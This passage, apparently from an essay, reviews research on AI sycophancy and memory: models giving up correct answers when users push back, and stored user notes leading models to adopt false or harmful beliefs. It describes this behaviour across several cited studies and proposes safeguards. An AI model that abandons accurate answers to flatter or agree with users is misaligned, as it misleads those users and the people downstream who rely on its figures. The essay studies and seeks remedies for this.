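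Many users would say only "We leave out patients who stopped taking the drug", which is the same explanation in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the model would need the trial's protocol, the patients' reasons for stopping and the summary's intended readers. Asking "Is this a convention in your field?" wouldn't help much, because someone who holds the false belief thinks it is. "Shall I also give the result for everyone randomised?" is a better question, because only someone who wants to hide that result has much reason to refuse.

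If the model follows the user's explanation, it makes one summary misleading. If the system also stores that explanation as a rule, the model will leave these patients out of later summaries too, even when nobody mentions them. A colleague who reads "75% against 60%" a month later will have no indication that patients were left out.

### How readily models accept wrong corrections

One safeguard would be a model that keeps a correct answer when the user disputes it, but language models often abandon such answers. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

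Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how models respond to objections in *Challenging the Evaluator*, using multiple-choice questions on medicine, logic and other subjects. They took questions on which two models disagreed and presented one model's answer to the other as an objection. The objection was wrong whenever the tested model had been right, and they chose a correct objection when it had been wrong. The table gives averages for eight models from 2024 and 2025.

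| How the model received the other answer | Gave up a correct answer | Replaced a wrong answer with the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Beside its own answer, with the model as judge | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| As a neutral follow-up, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| As a neutral follow-up, with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

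Adding reasoning to a wrong objection made it almost three times as persuasive, which is a serious risk for any system that asks users to explain errors. But reasoning also made correct objections more persuasive, and the gap between correct and wrong objections grew from 15 to 21 points, so the explanations were still useful on balance.

The bare assertion "The answer should be C" was the most persuasive, perhaps because the models treated it as an instruction. Doing so would be right for "The summary should use a prior", but not for a claim about whether a drug works.

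Training a model to resist pushback can make it harder to correct. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models gave up correct answers 17.1% to 73.6% of the time. When they received a reference note with relevant evidence, they corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers, but only 40% to 56% when the researchers presented the same note as the user's opinion. Most of the models were thus easily swayed by users who offered no evidence, and all four gave less weight to evidence when it seemed to come from a user.

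The researchers then trained the models to resist unsupported objections. This worked on three of the four models, but each of those three also became worse at accepting good evidence on three of the four datasets. On one dataset, Llama-3.1 gave in to pressure 32.9 points less often, but also accepted the reference note 53.7 points less often. A model trained this way might reject both the false claim about missing patients and the true statement that the team has a separate per-protocol table.

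Collecting explanations instead of ratings probably won't solve the problem either. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked three small open models after each stage of training. They found that most of the sycophancy was present before the models were trained on people's preferences between responses, the stage researchers often blame for it. The finished models gave up correct answers to maths and medical questions in 43% to 68% of disputes, compared with 51% to 61% before preference training, when they had only been fine-tuned on example answers.

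*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) is the test closest to the statistician's field. It added a wrong answer with a justification to probability problems, and every model configuration lost accuracy. Some of the strongest, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable when the justification was a real mistake by another model.

Studies disagree about how models respond when a user objects without giving new information. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that these objections make models abandon correct answers but don't help them fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the effect depends on how much the model may write before it answers, and that a model with room to reason can use such an objection to correct itself. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents damage correct work when users falsely accuse them of errors.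 Agents can do more damage than chatbots because they act on the accusation.

Newer models may be less sycophantic. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports Anthropic's own audit, in which Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. But the audit measures unprompted praise, agreement or contrition, so a low score is only weak evidence that a model will defend a correct answer.

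### What stored beliefs do to later answers

A user's history can distort a model's factual answers even when the user isn't disputing anything. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFQABench, a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Half require the user's history, and the other half are factual questions with the same answer for everyone. The paper tests three small models with four methods of adding information about the user to the prompt. Accuracy on the factual questions was only 8.8% to 40.4%.

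They also developed a remedy that indicates how much of this the history caused. It compares the model's internal state with the history, h(x, u), and without it, h(x):

v_u = h(x, u) − h(x)

A classifier estimates whether the history is interfering with a factual answer. If so, the system subtracts v_u, which returns the model to the state it would have had without the history. Factual accuracy rose to between 75% and 86% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method, and to 58% in the other. In one combination, accuracy on the personal questions fell from 47.2% to 37.6%. A gentler version kept accuracy on those questions at 46.4% and still raised factual accuracy from 17.2% to 75.2%. Both versions require access to the model's internals, so only its developer or someone with its weights can use them.

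The benchmark matches factual questions to users' conversations, so its percentages probably overstate the problem in everyday use. Still, accuracy fell steadily as the researchers included more of the user's history. They also had small language models play students who learned facts from larger ones. Students of personalized teachers were 10.5% less accurate on average, though nobody has shown the same effect in people.

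These histories were general conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a stored explanation that is wrong. Simulated users expressed a mistaken belief in a conversation, three commercial memory systems turned the conversation into notes, and a model then answered a related question with the notes in its prompt. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one the user's belief supported.

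| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The science column covers cases like the statistician's false claim, and the moral column covers cases like the harmful standard. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored false beliefs about science. On the moral questions, the user stated a norm that would justify an action most people consider wrong, and the model often adopted it. It may have treated the norm as a description of what the user wanted, as a system that learns personal standards is supposed to do.

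The notes did more harm than the full conversation, largely because they left out what the assistant had said. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's belief and 42.1% when it had argued against that belief. If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. An objection therefore does little good if it changes neither the user's mind nor the stored note.

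Even a later correction may not replace the original explanation. When three memory systems in *MemSyco-Bench* retrieved both a user's old preference and the updated one, Qwen3-8B answered correctly in only 24% to 35% of cases. If the statistician later wrote "I was wrong, include everyone," archiving the old rule would be safer than storing it alongside the correction.

### Who decides what is correct?

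Ghazouani's proposal has to deal with users whose definition of error rests on scientific denialism or a harmful ideology. According to the review in The Ilantic Journal, the paper outlines three positions on who should have authority, but doesn't choose between them.

Personalization could be limited to some domains, so that a system might learn a user's standards for writing style but not for medicine or statistics. The best argument for this is that it doesn't rely on the model's judgement during a dispute, since the experiments on sycophancy suggest that this judgement is poor. A mistaken explanation could affect the tone of a summary but never its figures. However, conventions and facts occur in the same domains. In statistics, the Bayesian team can choose its own prior, but it can't choose what effect dropping patients has. Excluding statistics would make the system useless to the team,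 while including it would let the system learn the false claim about dropping patients.

The user and the system can share authority over what counts as an error. Each has information the other lacks: the statistician knows what the protocol says and what the team must decide, and the model may have information on hundreds of trials in which dropping patients caused bias. If either can challenge the other, they should catch more mistakes together than either would alone. However, this works only if the model can distinguish good corrections from bad ones, and Ma and colleagues found that training models to resist bad corrections often made them reject good ones too. Sharing authority also leaves open who has the final say if neither side gives way, and who is responsible if the result causes harm.

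The case for giving users full control over what counts as an error is strongest when the user is an expert and bears the consequences. A model trained mostly on majority opinion might otherwise overrule a specialist whose field works differently, and the specialist would have no way to appeal. Full control also makes it clearer who is responsible, because the user chose the standard. But the consequences often fall on someone else. If a user decides that a drug summary can leave out side effects, the patients who would take the drug never agreed to that. Users also can't meaningfully consent to a mistake they don't know they are making.

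The statistician's three cases suggest dividing authority by the kind of claim instead of by domain. The user should have the final word on goals and on the choice between accepted methods. Evidence should settle factual questions, whoever raises them. Neither the user nor the system should be able to waive the interests of people who would be harmed. This is a form of shared authority, so it still depends on the system recognising which kind of claim it has received.

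### Recording a claim as the user's assumption

A practical compromise is to store the claim as the user's assumption, answer on that basis, and say when it conflicts with the evidence. For the false claim about missing patients, the record might read: "The user assumes that leaving out patients who stopped doesn't bias the comparison. This conflicts with the reasons that patients gave for stopping." The model could then write, "Among patients who kept taking the drug, 75% improved, compared with 60% on the placebo. Among everyone randomised, 60% improved in each group." The user gets the requested figure and can see that the difference disappears when everyone randomised is counted.

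For the per-protocol table, the compromise requires only a label. The system shouldn't add a warning just because a convention is unusual. If every Bayesian summary came with a reminder that most trials use frequentist methods, the team would soon stop reading warnings, including the important ones.

For some false claims, the model can't give a sensible answer that assumes the claim is true. For example, if a user believes that p = 0.08 means a 92% chance that the drug works, the model would be stating a falsehood if it wrote "there is a 92% chance". It could instead report the p-value, explain the mistake and offer to calculate the probability that the drug works, using a prior.

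The compromise fails when following the user's standard would harm others. The model might warn the statistician that the summary hides side effects, but the statistician could delete the warning before sending the summary to doctors. In that case, the model should decline to write the misleading version, offer an accurate one, and not store the rule.

No study has tested the whole compromise, but there is evidence about parts of it. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 and measured how often GPT-5.2 still adopted the user's belief on moral questions. The rate in this test before the changes was 41.0%.

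- A general warning that memories may contain misconceptions reduced the rate to 26.5%.
- Including the assistant's messages when extracting notes reduced it to 20.3%.
- Replacing the notes with a summary of what both sides had said reduced it to 12.8%.

The summary also slightly improved performance on a separate test of recalling facts from long conversations. This supports storing the objection with the claim, but the record must distinguish the two. When the researchers included the assistant's messages but labelled them as the user's, Mem0 often merged the belief and its correction into one contradictory opinion.

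Warnings about particular claims are probably better than general warnings. In *MemSyco-Bench*, an instruction to use memories with caution improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy by up to 31.6% when a memory conflicted with evidence, but reduced it by 13% to 21% on tasks where the model should have used the memory. Asking the model "Are you sure?" made its answers worse on average for all four methods of supplying memories that the paper reports results for.

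The system must also detect the conflict. Kim and Khashabi's results suggest checking a claim outside the conversation before storing it. A separate model call could compare the user's reasoning with the model's original reasoning, without any label showing which came from the user. The models in their study gave up correct answers less often when judging the two answers side by side than when the same reasoning was presented as an objection. The models were still wrong in 31% of the side-by-side comparisons, so the check could flag claims for the user to reconsider but shouldn't reject them automatically.

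### Narrower views, private beliefs and unequal effort

Even a legitimate standard can narrow what a user sees. If the Bayesian team's model never mentions p-values, the team might not realise that a journal's reviewers will ask about them. Ghazouani calls the wider risk cognitive lock-in. A model that learns to treat a way of reasoning as an error may stop presenting it, so the user has fewer chances to reconsider.

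Jain and Park (2025) found some evidence for this from real users in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, which gave models two weeks of context from 38 people. Profiles based on this context were associated with the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models mirrored users' viewpoints more only when they could infer them accurately. An error record may state a viewpoint outright, so it could make this mirroring more common, though nobody has tested that.

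Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which people who used sycophantic models became more extreme in their attitudes, more overconfident and more dependent on the model. Those experiments concerned sycophancy in general, so it is still a conjecture that learning from error explanations would narrow a person's views over months or years. A developer could reduce the risk by letting users ask for an answer that ignores their stored standards, or by occasionally showing the strongest alternative.

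The records would also be sensitive. A list of a statistician's complaints might reveal unpublished trial plans, professional disagreements and gaps in the statistician's knowledge. An employer could read a record marked "conflicts with the evidence" as proof of incompetence. Records that keep the user's exact words expose even more if someone else obtains them.

The records a system keeps about a user may also be wrong. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026) reports a study of 550 real conversations and about 19,000 human judgements. Models extracted unreliable information about users and selected two to three times as much of it as relevant as people did. People also rated the personalized responses no better than generic ones. These findings are a reason to store less and to let users inspect and delete what is stored. The study didn't measure how often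 records leak or how much harm a leak would do.

A system that learns from explanations works best for people who have the time, confidence and knowledge to write them. In the interviews by Sharma and colleagues, inexperienced users mostly gave up when an answer went wrong. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which sycophantic models misled novices during problem-solving, so the people who explain least may also be the least able to notice when a model has wrongly agreed with them. The *Ilantic Journal* review adds that developers could increase this inequality if they allocate storage by usage or payment.

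No study has measured how these differences affect answer quality over time. Sharing a team's or profession's conventions would spare newcomers some of the work, but it would also spread any mistaken rule to everyone who uses those conventions.
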